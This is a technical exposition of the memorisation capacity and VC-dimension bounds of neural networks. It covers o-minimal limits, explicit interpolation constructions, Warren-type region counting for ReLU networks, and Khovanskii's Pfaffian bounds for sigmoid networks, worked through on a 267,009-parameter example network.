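The result is explicitly qualitative. It gives no sharp constants and no bound that holds uniformly as networks grow, so it cannot show how capacity depends on P. In the count C·N^P, the unknown constant C can affect the limit more than the exponent P does. The theorem is compatible with C = 1, which would limit the example network's VC dimension to about 6 million, and with C equal to 2 to the power of a billion, which would raise that limit to just over a billion.

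Karpinski and Macintyre had already noted in 1997 that o-minimality guarantees that a bound exists, but not that it is a good one. Kratsios and colleagues hope to obtain numerical bounds from sharp o-minimality, a recent refinement that assigns each definable set a measure of complexity and uses it to bound the set's number of cells. This refinement is unnecessary for ReLU networks, because the number and degrees of the polynomials involved already determine an explicit bound.

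## Limits proportional to the number of parameters

A network with P parameters that is definable in an o-minimal structure cannot fit arbitrary real outputs on more than P inputs. Even with only two possible labels, if k is greater than 2P + 1, some set of k inputs in general position has a labelling that the network cannot fit. Both limits hold at any depth and for weights of any size. The proofs work by comparing dimensions rather than counting labellings.

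### Real outputs: at most one per parameter

Fix N inputs and let the parameters vary. The function

F(θ) = (f(x₁; θ), …, f(x_N; θ))

turns each setting of the P parameters into a list of N outputs, which is a point in N-dimensional space. The architecture can fit all real values on these inputs only if F reaches every point of that space.

A volume calculation rules this out when N is larger than P. Suppose that, within a unit cube of parameter space, moving θ by some distance moves F(θ) by at most K times that distance. The cube can be divided into n^P smaller cubes with sides 1/n. The outputs from each small cube fit in a region whose width is at most a constant times 1/n, so its volume is at most a constant times 1/n^N. The total volume of these regions is at most a constant times n^(P−N), which shrinks to zero as n grows, so the outputs from the whole unit cube have zero volume. Countably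 many unit cubes cover the parameter space, so the set of all possible outputs also has zero volume, because a countable union of zero-volume sets has zero volume.

Some definable networks have jumps, where no such K exists. But cell decomposition divides the parameter space into finitely many cells so that F is continuously differentiable on each one, and the calculation works on each cell. So if N > P, there are almost no lists of targets that the network can fit, and it fails with probability one on a list drawn at random from a smooth distribution.

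*Approximation in shift-invariant spaces with deep ReLU neural networks* (Yang, Li and Wang, 2020) gives a proof for ReLU networks that doesn't need cells. For these networks, F is continuous and piecewise polynomial, so a suitable K exists on every bounded region. The paper also covers networks with several output units. If each of N inputs has its own list of arbitrary real targets, P must be at least N times the length of the list. With ten output units, one for each digit's score, the example network would have 269,322 parameters and could fit arbitrary exact scores for at most 26,932 images.

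This limit holds however the N inputs are chosen. For piecewise polynomial activations, *Sharp Lower Bounds on Interpolation by Deep ReLU Neural Networks* notes that P must be at least a constant times N whenever the set of allowed targets is infinite, even if it contains only the integers. The number of examples can be much larger than the number of parameters only if the set of targets is finite.

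The definition of memorisation in *Provable Memorization via Deep Neural Networks using Sub-linear Parameters* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2020) requires only approximate fitting, meaning that the network can bring every output within any chosen positive error of its target. The family c·sin(ωx) can do this for any number of rationally independent inputs, although it has only two parameters and F is smooth. Its set of possible outputs has zero volume but comes arbitrarily close to every list of targets. A definable family cannot do this when N > P, because adding the limit points of a definable set does not raise its dimension. Almost every list of targets therefore lies at some positive distance from all the outputs the network can produce.

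### Why continuity is not enough

In 1890 Giuseppe Peano found a continuous curve that passes through every point of a square. David Hilbert found one that is easier to describe. He divided the interval from 0 to 1 into four equal parts and the unit square into four smaller squares, and matched them so that consecutive parts go to squares that share a side. He then divided every part and every square into four again, keeping consecutive squares adjacent, and so on. After k steps there are 4^k intervals of length 4^−k, matched with 4^k squares of side 2^−k.

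In the limit, each θ determines one point (p(θ), q(θ)), and the curve reaches every point of the square. The curve is continuous because two parameters less than 4^−k apart give points in the same small square or in adjacent ones.

Now take the family

f(x; θ) = (2 − x)·p(θ) + (x − 1)·q(θ).

For each θ this is a straight line in x, with value p(θ) at x = 1 and q(θ) at x = 2. A single parameter can therefore fit any two values between 0 and 1 on these two inputs. The volume calculation fails because the 4^k squares each have area 4^−k, so their total area is 1 for every k. If the outputs changed by at most K times the change in θ, the image of each interval would have area at most a constant times 16^−k, and the total would shrink to zero as k grows.

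Madden and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Memory capacity of two layer neural networks with smooth activations*, exclude such curves by proving their upper limit only for continuously differentiable activations. This condition also excludes ReLU, whereas requiring definability instead would exclude the curves but still allow ReLU.

### The rank of the Jacobian

The Jacobian of F at θ is an N × P matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the output on input xᵢ changes with the parameter θⱼ. The rank of the matrix is the number of independent directions in which small parameter changes can move the list of outputs. The rank cannot exceed P, and it may be lower because different parameters can have overlapping effects.

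In a ReLU network, for instance, doubling a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights changes no output. Each hidden unit therefore reduces the maximum possible rank by one. The example network has 512 hidden units, so the rank is at most 267,009 − 512 = 266,497, and the limit on real outputs falls to that number.

The rank also depends on θ. *On Functional Dimension and Persistent Pseudodimension* (2024) treats this kind of local dimension as a property of each parameter setting, not of the architecture, and mentions experiments in which an approximation to it varied across parameter space. In an extreme case, the biases in the second hidden layer are so negative that every unit there outputs zero on all the data. Small changes to any parameter except the output bias then have no effect on the network's outputs on the data, so the rank is 1.

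A high rank shows that fitting is possible. If the rank is N at some setting θ₀, small changes of the parameters can move the outputs in every direction, so F reaches every point in a small ball around F(θ₀). Madden and Thrampoulidis extend this to distant targets by doubling the network. For any list of targets y, the point F(θ₀) + ε(y − F(θ₀)) lies in the ball if ε is small enough, so some setting θ₁ produces it. Solving for y gives

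y = (1/ε)·F(θ₁) − ((1 − ε)/ε)·F(θ₀).

We can therefore place two copies of the network side by side, one with parameters θ₁ and the other with θ₀, and include the two factors in the output weights to produce y exactly.

They apply this to a network with one hidden layer of m neurons,

f(x) = Σ_k v_k · ψ(w_k·x + b_k),

where ψ is the activation. It has md + 2m parameters. The derivative of the i-th output with respect to the j-th weight of neuron k is v_k · ψ′(w_k·xᵢ + b_k) · xᵢⱼ. The proof starts with a network of m/2 neurons, which has md/2 such weights, and shows that their part of the Jacobian has rank N for almost all inputs as long as N ≤ md/2. The rank is N exactly when a certain sum of squared determinants is nonzero. This sum is an analytic function of the weights and inputs, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of zero volume. Expanding it as a power series shows that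 it is not zero everywhere.

Doubling the smaller network gives m neurons, for even m, and a capacity of at least ⌊md/2⌋ real values. This is within a factor of 2(1 + 2/d) of the upper limit md + 2m. For example, a network with 256 tanh neurons and 784 inputs has 201,216 parameters. It can fit any real values on almost any set of 100,352 images, but cannot fit every choice of values on more than 201,216 images. A particular data set is not one of the exceptions if the rank is N for at least one choice of weights, and random weights are usually enough to show this.

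The theorem applies to any activation that is analytic near some point, unless it is a polynomial there with too few terms. The activation t³ meets this condition for 100,000 inputs of dimension 100. Madden and Thrampoulidis count ReLU among the activations that are analytic at a point, but ReLU is linear near every such point, so their condition on polynomials restricts the theorem to N ≤ d for ReLU. *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues, 2020) had already covered ReLU for larger N with an explicit construction.

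### Labels: a limit of 2P + 1

The volume calculation does not limit a family that only has to produce labels, because its outputs do not have to fill a space. However, Sontag showed in 1997 that for certain classes of analytic functions with P parameters, there is a non-empty open set of samples, each containing 2P + 2 inputs, that the class cannot shatter. "Open" means that any sample in the set can move slightly in any direction and remain in the set, so a general-position condition cannot exclude all of these samples.

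Straight lines in the plane show why. Suppose a classifier labels points 1 above the line y = θ₁x + θ₂ and 0 elsewhere, so it has P = 2 parameters. Suppose also that three discs, each containing two points, sit at the corners of a triangle and are small enough that no straight line meets all three. A line that gives the two points in a disc different labels must pass between them, and so must meet the disc. No line can do this for all three discs, so the family cannot shatter these 2P + 2 = 6 points.

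The same argument works for every definable family. For each θ, consider the region of inputs that get label 1. The boundary of a definable region in d dimensions has dimension at most d − 1. So for a fixed θ, the lists of P + 1 points that all lie on this boundary form a set of dimension at most (P + 1)(d − 1). Letting θ vary adds at most P dimensions, and the total is

P + (P + 1)(d − 1) = (P + 1)d − 1.

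This is one less than the dimension of the space of all lists of P + 1 points. A definable set of lower dimension is not dense in the space, so it misses some open box. This box is a product of P + 1 smaller boxes, one for each point in the list, and no parameter setting has a boundary that meets all of them.

Now put two inputs in each small box. Suppose some θ gave different labels to the two inputs in every box. The label would then change somewhere on the straight segment between them, so every box would contain a point of the boundary, which contradicts the choice of boxes. The family therefore cannot produce a labelling that splits every pair, whichever two inputs we choose in each box. This gives an open set of samples with 2(P + 1) = 2P + 2 inputs that the family cannot shatter.

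Roughly, each parameter allows the boundary to pass through one more chosen place, so P parameters are not enough for P + 1 places. The argument relies on definability twice, because without it the boundary of a set can have full dimension, and a set of low dimension can come close to every point.

For piecewise-analytic functions, which include ReLU and threshold networks, Sontag states a slightly weaker result. Later accounts differ on the theorem's scope. Park and colleagues describe it as covering analytic definable activations, while *Sharp Lower Bounds on Interpolation* applies the full limit to piecewise polynomial ones. The boundary argument justifies this wider use, because a piecewise polynomial network is semialgebraic and the boundary includes the places where its output jumps. The limit of 2P + 1 therefore holds for threshold, ReLU and sigmoid networks, and for transformers with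 a fixed sequence length.

The limit for the example network is 534,019 inputs. If the inputs need only be distinct, they may all lie on a line, where the network is equivalent to one with 66,561 parameters. The limits then fall to 66,561 real values and 133,123 labels.

Not every network can attain 2P + 1. A single threshold unit, with or without a bias, cannot shatter any set of more than P inputs. In other networks the VC dimension can be far above 2P + 1, because it depends on only one favourable set of inputs.

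### How close the pairs have to be

The boxes in the argument may be tiny. *Sharp Lower Bounds on Interpolation* estimates how close the inputs in a pair must be for the limit to apply. It takes T equally spaced points on a line, groups them into T/2 neighbouring pairs, and chooses N/2 of these pairs. A network that shatters every set of N of these points can give the left point of each chosen pair one label and the right point the other. For fixed N, the number of ways to choose the pairs grows like T^(N/2).

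A single labelling can serve many choices of pairs, but their number is bounded regardless of T, because a fixed network's output changes sign along the line only a bounded number of times. The network can produce at most a constant times T^P labellings of T points. As T grows, these labellings can serve all the choices only if N/2 ≤ P, which is Sontag's limit again.

Tracking the constants gives an explicit threshold for the separation δ. If a piecewise linear network shatters every set of N inputs in the unit ball with separation δ < e^(−cN), where the constant c depends on the activation, then P is at least N/6. For piecewise polynomial activations in general, the proof needs δ below e^(−cN²).

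Digital images are much further apart. Two different 28 × 28 greyscale images with 256 brightness levels are at least 1 level apart and at most 28 × 255 = 7,140, so the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest cannot exceed 7,140, however many images there are. Linear limits need not apply to such data. Park and colleagues fit N well-separated inputs with order N^(2/3) parameters, and *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) reduces this to order √N, ignoring a slowly growing factor.

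### Fitting any distinct inputs

Without such conditions, the best possible capacity is proportional to P, and simple networks achieve it. As *An Exponential Improvement on the Memorization Capacity of Deep Threshold Networks* (2021) recounts, a 2017 paper by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, also known for its experiments on random labels, proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer can fit any N real values with N neurons and 2N + d weights. The network is

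f(x) = Σ_j v_j · max(0, a·x − b_j),

where all N neurons share the same d weights a.

First choose a so that the numbers zᵢ = a·xᵢ are all different. This is possible because two inputs have the same value only when a is perpendicular to their difference, and finitely many such restrictions leave plenty of choices. Number the inputs so that z₁ < z₂ < … < z_N, and choose the biases between these values:

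b₁ < z₁ < b₂ < z₂ < … < b_N < z_N.

Neuron j is zero on every input before the j-th and positive from the j-th on. The network's output on the first input therefore depends only on v₁, its output on the second only on v₁ and v₂, and so on. We can then solve for the output weights one at a time.

For instance, a straight line cannot produce the values 0, 1, 0 on the inputs 1, 2, 3. With a = 1 and biases 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, the equations are

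| Input | Equation | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5v₁ = 0 | v₁ = 0 |
| 2 | 1.5v₁ + 0.5v₂ = 1 | v₂ = 2 |
| 3 | 2.5v₁ + 1.5v₂ + 0.5v₃ = 0 | v₃ = −6 |

The network needs about two parameters per example, which is within a factor of two of the best possible. This count depends on the neurons sharing the same d weights. In an ordinary fully connected layer, each neuron has its own d weights, so for 60,000 images of 784 pixels the total would be about 47 million instead of 120,784. An earlier layer with a single ReLU unit can avoid this increase without weight sharing. The unit computes a·x plus a constant large enough to keep the sum positive. With all weights and biases free, that network has 3N + d + 2 parameters.

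A second wide layer reduces the number of neurons needed to memorise N data points. Guang-Bin Huang proved in 2003 that a sigmoid network with two hidden layers needs only order √N neurons, though still order N parameters. *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers* (2018) proved that the same orders hold for ReLU networks. Vershynin credits that paper with removing the need for more neurons than data points.

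In the example network, the first hidden layer can project the inputs onto a line as before, where they form 128 groups of 128 consecutive points. The layer needs 255 units, two to place kinks in each of the 127 gaps between neighbouring groups and one to set the initial slope. The input to each second-layer unit is then a straight line over each group, and the unit's incoming weights can set the line for each group separately. After ReLU, the unit acts as a hinge in every group, with a different position and steepness in each.

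Within a group, 128 hinges can fit 128 values by the same one-at-a-time calculation. Some hinges must bend upwards in one group and downwards in another, but the groups share each unit's single output weight. So each hinge needs two units, one with output weight 1 and one with −1, and the second layer uses all 256 of its units. The example network can therefore fit any real values on any 128 × 128 = 16,384 distinct inputs. In general, two layers of width w fit about w²/4 values this way, so N values need about 4√N neurons.

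More layers can replace width. Yang and colleagues show that a ReLU network of width 4w + 4 and depth L + 2 can fit any non-negative values at w²L distinct inputs. It has about 16w²L parameters when w and L are large, so this construction is also within a constant factor of the limit.

### Using the weights on the inputs

These constructions project all inputs onto a line, so the 200,704 weights between the pixels and the first hidden layer do not add to their capacity. Those weights can also store data if the inputs are in general position, meaning here that no d + 1 of them lie on one hyperplane. Eric Baum showed in 1988 that a threshold network with one hidden layer can fit any labels on N such inputs with ⌈N/d⌉ hidden neurons.

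At most N/2 inputs have the rarer label, and these can be divided into groups of d. For each group, a hyperplane passes through its d points and misses all the other inputs. Two threshold neurons, with parallel hyperplanes just on either side of this one, mark out a thin slab that contains only that group. Each pair of neurons handles d inputs, so about N/d neurons are enough. Baum also gave a data set that requires at least ⌈N/d⌉ neurons in the first layer of any threshold network, as *An Exponential Improvement on the Memorization Capacity* notes. His lower limit on the number of connections was of order N/log N. Sontag's lower limit is higher, at (N − 1)/2 parameters for a network that must fit every set in general position.

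The example network can use Baum's idea with ReLU units. For each group, let t be an affine function that is zero on the group's hyperplane and nonzero on all other inputs. Two first-layer units compute max(0, t) and max(0, −t), which add up to |t|. One second-layer unit computes max(0, 1 − |t|/ε), which is 1 on the group and 0 on every other input if ε is small enough. The 256 first-layer units can handle 128 groups of 784 inputs with the rarer label. Since at most half the inputs have the rarer label, the network can fit any labels on any 2 × 128 × 784 = 200,704 inputs in general position.

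For real outputs, Bubeck and colleagues need four times as many neurons as Baum. A difference of two ReLU units gives a ramp r(t), which rises steadily for t between −ε and ε and is flat outside that range. With t as before, take the difference

(r(t + δ·s(x)) − r(t)) / δ,

where s(x) is a linear function plus a constant and δ is very small. On the group, where t = 0, this equals s(x). On all other inputs both ramps are flat and cancel out. Since s can take any values on the d points of the group, four neurons fit d real values. The first layer of the example network has room for 64 such groups, or 50,176 inputs, and two units in the second layer can pass on the positive and negative parts of the sum. Dividing by δ makes some weights very large. Bubeck and colleagues show that the weights in such constructions are far larger than necessary, and give a training method that approximately fits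 the data with nearly the smallest possible weights.

The difficulty with deep threshold networks is that each neuron outputs only 0 or 1. Vershynin chooses the weights of the first two layers at random and sets the thresholds so high that each neuron responds to few inputs. If the inputs are unit vectors with enough separation, the vectors of responses to different inputs are then nearly perpendicular to each other. A later neuron with n incoming connections can fit the labels of roughly n such inputs, and many neurons work in parallel, each fitting a different batch. The network can fit N labels once the number of connections beyond the first two layers of weights reaches a constant times N·log⁵ N, subject to mild limits on how much the layer widths may differ.

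This is nearly proportional to N for very large N, but log⁵ N is already about 160,000 at N = 60,000. The theorem also gives no guarantee for the example network, because the count excludes the first two layers of weights and the output weights, and the network has no other weights.

The explicit constructions and the two limits leave the following ranges for the example network.

| What the network must fit | Always possible up to | Not always possible above |
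|---|---|---|
| Real values on any distinct inputs | 16,384 | 66,561 |
| Real values on inputs in general position | 50,176 | 267,009 |
| Labels on any distinct inputs | 16,384 | 133,123 |
| Labels on inputs in general position | 200,704 | 534,019 |

Datasets of handwritten digits usually have some pixels that are black in every image. A single such pixel puts all the images on one hyperplane, so they are not in general position. Dropping the constant pixels may restore general position, but it also lowers d, which lowers the guarantee. With 700 varying pixels, for example, the guarantee for labels would be 256 × 700 = 179,200 images.

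## Bounding the VC dimension by counting label patterns

The VC dimension depends on one favourable set of inputs, so the limit of 2P + 1 labels does not apply to it. We bound the size of that set by counting labellings.

For N fixed inputs, each output f(xᵢ; θ) is a function of θ alone. The zero sets of these N functions cut the parameter space into regions, and no label changes within a region. To bound the VC dimension, we therefore bound the number of regions from above and find an N for which this bound is less than 2^N.

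### Counting the regions

Three straight lines in general position cut the plane into seven regions, which is the total of one plane, three lines and three crossing points. In the same way, N lines give 1 + N + C(N, 2) regions. Hugh Warren proved in 1968 that a similar sum is an upper bound on the number of regions for curved surfaces in any number of dimensions. If the surfaces cross without touching tangentially, the number of regions is at most the total number of connected pieces in all their intersections, counting the whole space as one piece.

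In P dimensions, more than P surfaces that cross cleanly have no point in common. Each intersection therefore involves at most P of the N surfaces, and for N ≥ P there are at most (eN/P)^P ways to choose them. If no intersection has more than B pieces, the number of regions is at most

B · (eN/P)^P.

The second factor depends only on the numbers of surfaces and parameters. The shape of the surfaces affects only B. For polynomials of degree at most D, Bézout's theorem limits the number of clean crossing points of P surfaces to D^P, and a 1964 theorem of John Milnor gives B ≤ 2(2D)^P for intersections of any dimension. The limit on the number of regions becomes

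2 · (2eND/P)^P.

Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, use the bound in this form, which also covers sign patterns that occur only where some polynomial is exactly zero. Suppose we choose one parameter setting for each pattern and replace each surface p = 0 by p = ε, where ε is positive but smaller than every positive value the polynomials take at the chosen settings. Each chosen setting then lies inside a region, and settings with different patterns lie in different regions. Almost every choice of the small numbers ε also removes any tangential contact.

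As a small case, take the circles that label points in the plane. A circle has three parameters, its centre (a, b) and its radius r, and a point (u, v) gets label 1 if

r² − (u − a)² − (v − b)² > 0.

For a fixed point, the left side is a polynomial of degree 2 in a, b and r. N points can therefore receive at most 2(4eN/3)³ label patterns, or about 95N³.

| N | Limit on labellings | 2^N |
|---|---|---|
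| 4 | 6,100 | 16 |
| 10 | 95,200 | 1,024 |
| 19 | 653,000 | 524,288 |
| 20 | 762,000 | 1,048,576 |

Circles therefore cannot shatter any set of 20 points, so their VC dimension is at most 19. The true value is 3. Treating r² − a² − b² as a single parameter makes the polynomial linear in the parameters, which lowers the bound to 15. The improvement is small because the bound depends only logarithmically on the degree.

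### ReLU networks, one layer at a time

Each unit in a ReLU network switches between two formulas, so the network's output is not a polynomial in the parameters. Once we fix which units are on (have positive totals) for each input, the output is a polynomial. Bartlett and colleagues therefore count the on–off patterns layer by layer.

In the first layer of the example network, each unit's total on a fixed input is a weighted sum of known pixel values plus a bias. N inputs and 256 units therefore give 256N polynomials of degree 1 in 200,960 parameters. The signs of these polynomials divide the parameter space into regions. Within a region, each unit stays either on or off for a given input, so it outputs either its total or zero.

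The second layer multiplies these outputs by further weights, so its totals have degree 2. Their signs divide each region again. The final output has degree 3, and its N signs are the labels.

| Layer | Units | Degree | Parameters in this and earlier layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 1 | 200,960 |
| 2 | 256 | 2 | 266,752 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 267,009 |

The number of labellings is at most the product of the limits for the separate steps. For a network with kᵢ units in layer i and Pᵢ parameters in layers 1 to i, the product is

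∏_{i=1}^{L} 2 · (2eN · i · kᵢ / Pᵢ)^(Pᵢ).

For the example network, this product drops below 2^N at about N = 10.2 million, so the VC dimension is at most about 10.2 million. Bartlett and colleagues also solve the inequality in general. Their formula is

L + (P₁ + … + P_L) · log₂(4eR · log₂(2eR)), where R = Σ i · kᵢ.

It is slightly looser than the product and gives 12.2 million.

Each Pᵢ is at most P, so the sum in brackets is at most PL. The VC dimension of a ReLU network is therefore at most of order PL log P, which simplifies to order P log P when the depth is fixed.

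For the example network, P · L · log₂ P is about 14.4 million. This number is not a proved limit, because the theorem gives the bound only up to a constant factor, which may not be 1. The rule "label 1 if x ≥ a", for example, has P = 1, so P · L · log₂ P is zero, but its VC dimension is 1. The product or the explicit formula is safer for a particular network.

The sum P₁ + … + P_L counts each first-layer parameter L times and each last-layer parameter once. In the example network it is 734,721, or about 2.75 times P. Bartlett and colleagues call the ratio of this sum to P the effective depth. They suggest that connections near the input add more to the VC dimension than connections near the output. Consistent with this, the deep networks with the largest known VC dimensions have most of their parameters near the input.

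For threshold networks, the bound does not depend on depth. Within a region, each unit outputs a fixed 0 or 1 on each input, so the totals in the next layer depend only on that layer's parameters. The sum in the formula then equals P, and the VC dimension is at most of order P log P. With threshold units, the example network's limit would be 4.3 million. Cover in 1968 and Baum and David Haussler in 1989 had obtained a bound of the same order by other methods, and Wolfgang Maass proved in 1994 that some threshold networks attain it.

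If the pieces of the activation are polynomials of degree 2 or more, the degree of the totals grows exponentially with the depth L, and its logarithm, which is proportional to L, adds a further term to the bound. *Almost Linear VC-Dimension Bounds for Piecewise Polynomial Networks* (Bartlett, Maiorov and Meir, 1998) gives an upper bound of order PL log P + PL². At fixed depth this is again of order P log P.

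The upper bound of order PL log P is nearly the best possible for ReLU networks, because some of these networks have a VC dimension of at least a constant times PL log(P/L). The two expressions have the same order unless L is almost as large as P.

Similar limits hold for the pseudodimension, which measures capacity for real outputs. It is the largest N for which there are N inputs and N real thresholds such that the network can place the outputs above or below their thresholds in all 2^N combinations. *A general approximation lower bound in L^p norm* (2022) reduces this to the VC dimension in a standard way, by adding an input that holds the threshold and a weight that subtracts it from the output. The pseudodimension is therefore at most the VC dimension of a network with one more input and one more parameter.

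### The quadratic bound of Goldberg and Jerrum

When the depth is close to the number of parameters, PL log P exceeds P². In 1995, Paul Goldberg and Mark Jerrum proved an upper bound of order P² for piecewise polynomial activations with bounded degree and a bounded number of pieces. Their method lists all the polynomials that could affect the network's output and applies Warren's bound once.

Their general theorem concerns any rule that combines s polynomial inequalities of degree at most D by "and", "or" and "not". If the rule has P parameters, its VC dimension is at most

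2P · log₂(8eDs).

Bartlett and colleagues illustrate such a rule with two ReLU units that receive a single number x, have no biases, and send their outputs to a third unit. The sign of

w₃ · max(0, w₁x) + w₄ · max(0, w₂x)

depends on five inequalities. Two of them say whether w₁x and w₂x are positive. The other three concern the output when only the first unit is on, when only the second is on, and when both are on. With P = 4, s = 5 and D = 3 (counting x as a variable), the theorem gives a limit of 66. The true VC dimension is 2, because all positive inputs get the same label and so do all negative ones.

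In a larger ReLU network, a unit's total can depend on which earlier units are on. We therefore need at most one polynomial for the first unit, two for the second, four for the third and so on, which adds up to fewer than 2^k for k units. Although s is exponential in k, the theorem's bound depends on s only through its logarithm. The VC dimension is therefore at most of order Pk, as Bartlett and colleagues show. Every unit has a bias, so k is at most P, which gives Goldberg and Jerrum's limit of order P².

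For the example network, k is 513. Applying Warren's bound once to all these polynomials limits the VC dimension to about 140 million, compared with 10.2 million from the layered count. P² is about 71 billion. The layered count gives a bound of lower order whenever the average layer has many more than log P units, as in most networks in use. Using all the polynomials at once gives the tighter bound for very deep, narrow networks.

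### Sigmoid networks

The output of a sigmoid network is not a polynomial in the parameters on any region, so Bézout's theorem and Milnor's bound do not apply. Warren's count of intersections still does, since it needs only smooth surfaces and a limit B on the number of pieces. Karpinski and Macintyre turned this into a general theorem: if the label depends on the signs of s smooth functions, the VC dimension is at most

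2 log₂ B + (16 + 2 log₂ s) · P.

The theorem reduces the problem to finding B. Askold Khovanskii had provided the means in the 1980s with his theory of Pfaffian functions.

A Pfaffian chain is a list of functions in which each function's derivatives are polynomials in the variables, the function itself and the functions before it. A Pfaffian function is a polynomial in the variables and the functions of such a chain. The sigmoid σ forms a chain by itself, because σ′ = σ(1 − σ). *Khovanskiĭ's Bézout-Type Theorem for Pfaffian Functions* (Lotz and Natarajan, 2026) lists more examples, including every one in this table except the last.

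| Activation | Chain | Length | Highest degree of a derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | e^t | 1 | 1 |
| Sigmoid | σ(t) | 1 | 2 |
| Tanh | tanh t | 1 | 2 |
| Arctangent | 1/(1 + t²), arctan t | 2 | 3 |
| GELU | e^(−t²/2), normal probability below t | 2 | 2 |

Khovanskii's theorem extends Bézout's from polynomials to Pfaffian functions. Take n equations in n unknowns, of degrees β₁, …, βₙ in the unknowns and a chain of length q, and let α be the highest degree of a derivative in the chain. The number of isolated solutions at which the surfaces cross cleanly is at most

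2^(q(q−1)/2) · β₁⋯βₙ · (β₁ + … + βₙ − n + min(n, q)·α + 1)^q.

When q = 0, this is Bézout's limit. The equation e^x = ax + b has n, q, α and β₁ all equal to 1, so the limit is 2. This limit is reached when a = 1 and b = 2, since the line y = x + 2 meets the curve y = e^x twice.

The proof removes the functions of the chain one at a time, starting with the last, which we replace by a new unknown y. The n equations then have n + 1 unknowns and describe a curve, and the original solutions are the points where the curve crosses the graph of the removed function. By Rolle's theorem, a differentiable function has a point of zero slope between any two neighbouring zeros. In Khovanskii's version, a certain determinant is zero at some point on the curve between any two neighbouring crossings. We can therefore bound the number of crossings by counting the solutions of a system with one more equation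 and one fewer function.

Each removal adds an equation whose degree is roughly the sum of the degrees of all the previous equations, including those added by earlier removals. The degree of the new equation therefore about doubles each time. After q removals, the product of the new degrees contains the factor 1 · 2 · 4 ⋯ 2^(q−1), which equals 2^(q(q−1)/2).

To apply this to a network, Karpinski and Macintyre need the length of the chain. An intersection involves at most P surfaces, and so at most P inputs. Each of the k units produces a separate sigmoid value on each input, so the chain can have about Pk functions. The first factor in Khovanskii's bound is then about 2^((Pk)²/2), and the resulting limit on the VC dimension is of order P²k². Since k can be nearly as large as P, the limit can be of order P⁴.

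For a sigmoid version of the example network, the leading term (Pk)² is about 1.9 × 10^16, more than a billion times the limit for the ReLU version. Most of this difference comes from the proof method, because the layer-by-layer count has no equivalent for activations that aren't piecewise polynomial. Nothing suggests that replacing ReLU with the sigmoid raises capacity that much.

The leading term also grows with the square of the length of the activation's own chain, so it is four times as large for arctangent and GELU, whose chains have length 2, as for the sigmoid, whose chain has length 1. The degrees affect the limit only through logarithms.

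Sharing parameters does not shorten the chain. D'Inverno, Bianchini and Scarselli (2024), in *VC dimension of Graph Neural Networks with Pfaffian activation functions*, study networks that apply the same weights at every node of a graph. Each node has its own copy of every unit, and each copy adds functions to the chain. The paper's upper bound on the VC dimension therefore grows with the square of the number of nodes, even though P stays the same.

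### Between P² and P⁴

Pascal Koiran and Eduardo Sontag proved in 1995 that some sigmoid networks have a VC dimension of at least order P², so the largest possible VC dimension lies between order P² and order P⁴. The gap is wide even for a single hidden layer with real inputs, where Huang and Li list a lower bound of order P log P and an upper bound of order P²k².

The gap comes from the factor 2^(q(q−1)/2). In *Bounding VC-Dimension for Neural Networks* (1995), Karpinski and Macintyre traced the leading term Pk(Pk − 1) in their upper bound to this factor. They were working on a way to remove all the exponentials at once, which they expected would reduce the term to Pk. Two years later they still suspected that a factor of order q^q would be enough. Its logarithm is q log q, so the upper bound on the VC dimension would drop to order Pk log P. Since k is at most P, this would match the lower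 bound up to a logarithm.

Three decades later, no one had found the expected improvement. In *Parameterwise Sharpness of Khovanskii's Bézout-type Bound for Pfaffian Functions*, Bickerton, Harrison and colleagues (2026) construct Pfaffian functions with at least α^q zeros and, for fixed n and q, systems of degree β with on the order of β^(n+q) solutions. The bound therefore grows at the right rate in α and in β.

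Its growth in q appears to be far too fast. The function

e^(e^x) − x² − 5x − 5

has a chain of length 2, and Khovanskii's bound allows it 64 zeros. It has 3. Bickerton and colleagues report a belief among specialists that the true growth is exponential in q, not in q². They show that it cannot be slower than 2^q, and say that any improvement to the bound would be a major breakthrough. Lotz and Natarajan's new proof sharpens the last factor when the chain depends on few of the variables, but it keeps the factor 2^(q(q−1)/2).

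Papers that need a VC bound for smooth networks still use Karpinski and Macintyre's 1997 result. *H²(Ω) A Priori Error Bounds for Boundary-Adapted PINNs Solving Elliptic Dirichlet Problems* (2026) uses their method to derive its VC bounds for tanh networks. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (November 2026) cites their theorem as the basis of the best earlier lower bound on the size of constant-depth sigmoid networks. The general gap thus appears to be open in late 2026.

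### One hidden layer and whole-number inputs

A much better limit is available for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer if the inputs are whole numbers of bounded size. In that case a change of variables turns the output into a ratio of polynomials. Replace each weight w_v of a hidden unit by u_v = e^(−w_v), and its bias b by u₀ = e^(−b). The unit's output on an input x = (x₁, …, x_d) is then

1 / (1 + u₀ · u₁^(x₁) ⋯ u_d^(x_d)).

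If the x_v are non-negative whole numbers, the denominator is a polynomial in the new variables. The network's output is a weighted sum of such fractions plus a constant. Multiplying the output by all the denominators, which are positive, gives a polynomial with the same sign, so Warren's bound applies.

A network with 784 pixel inputs, each a brightness from 0 to 255, and a single hidden layer of 256 sigmoid units has P = 201,217 parameters. The polynomials can have a degree of about 51 million, but Warren's bound depends on the degree only through its logarithm, which is about 26, so it limits the VC dimension to about 6.7 million. The leading term of the general limit is about 2.7 × 10^15. For whole-number inputs of absolute value at most m, Huang and Li quote a limit of 2P · log₂(60dm) from a textbook by Martin Anthony and Peter Bartlett.

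The change of variables fails for a second hidden layer. The inputs to that layer are sigmoid values, which are not whole numbers, so the exponential of a weight times an input is no longer a whole-number power of a single new variable.

*New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds* uses the difference between the two cases to study how many units a network needs. The selection function takes a list of n bits and a position, and returns the bit at that position. Suppose a sigmoid network with k units computes this function. If we fix the weights, the list only adds a constant to each unit's total, so the list acts as k adjustable biases. We can give the n positions any labels by choosing the list. A family with k parameters and k units therefore shatters n inputs.

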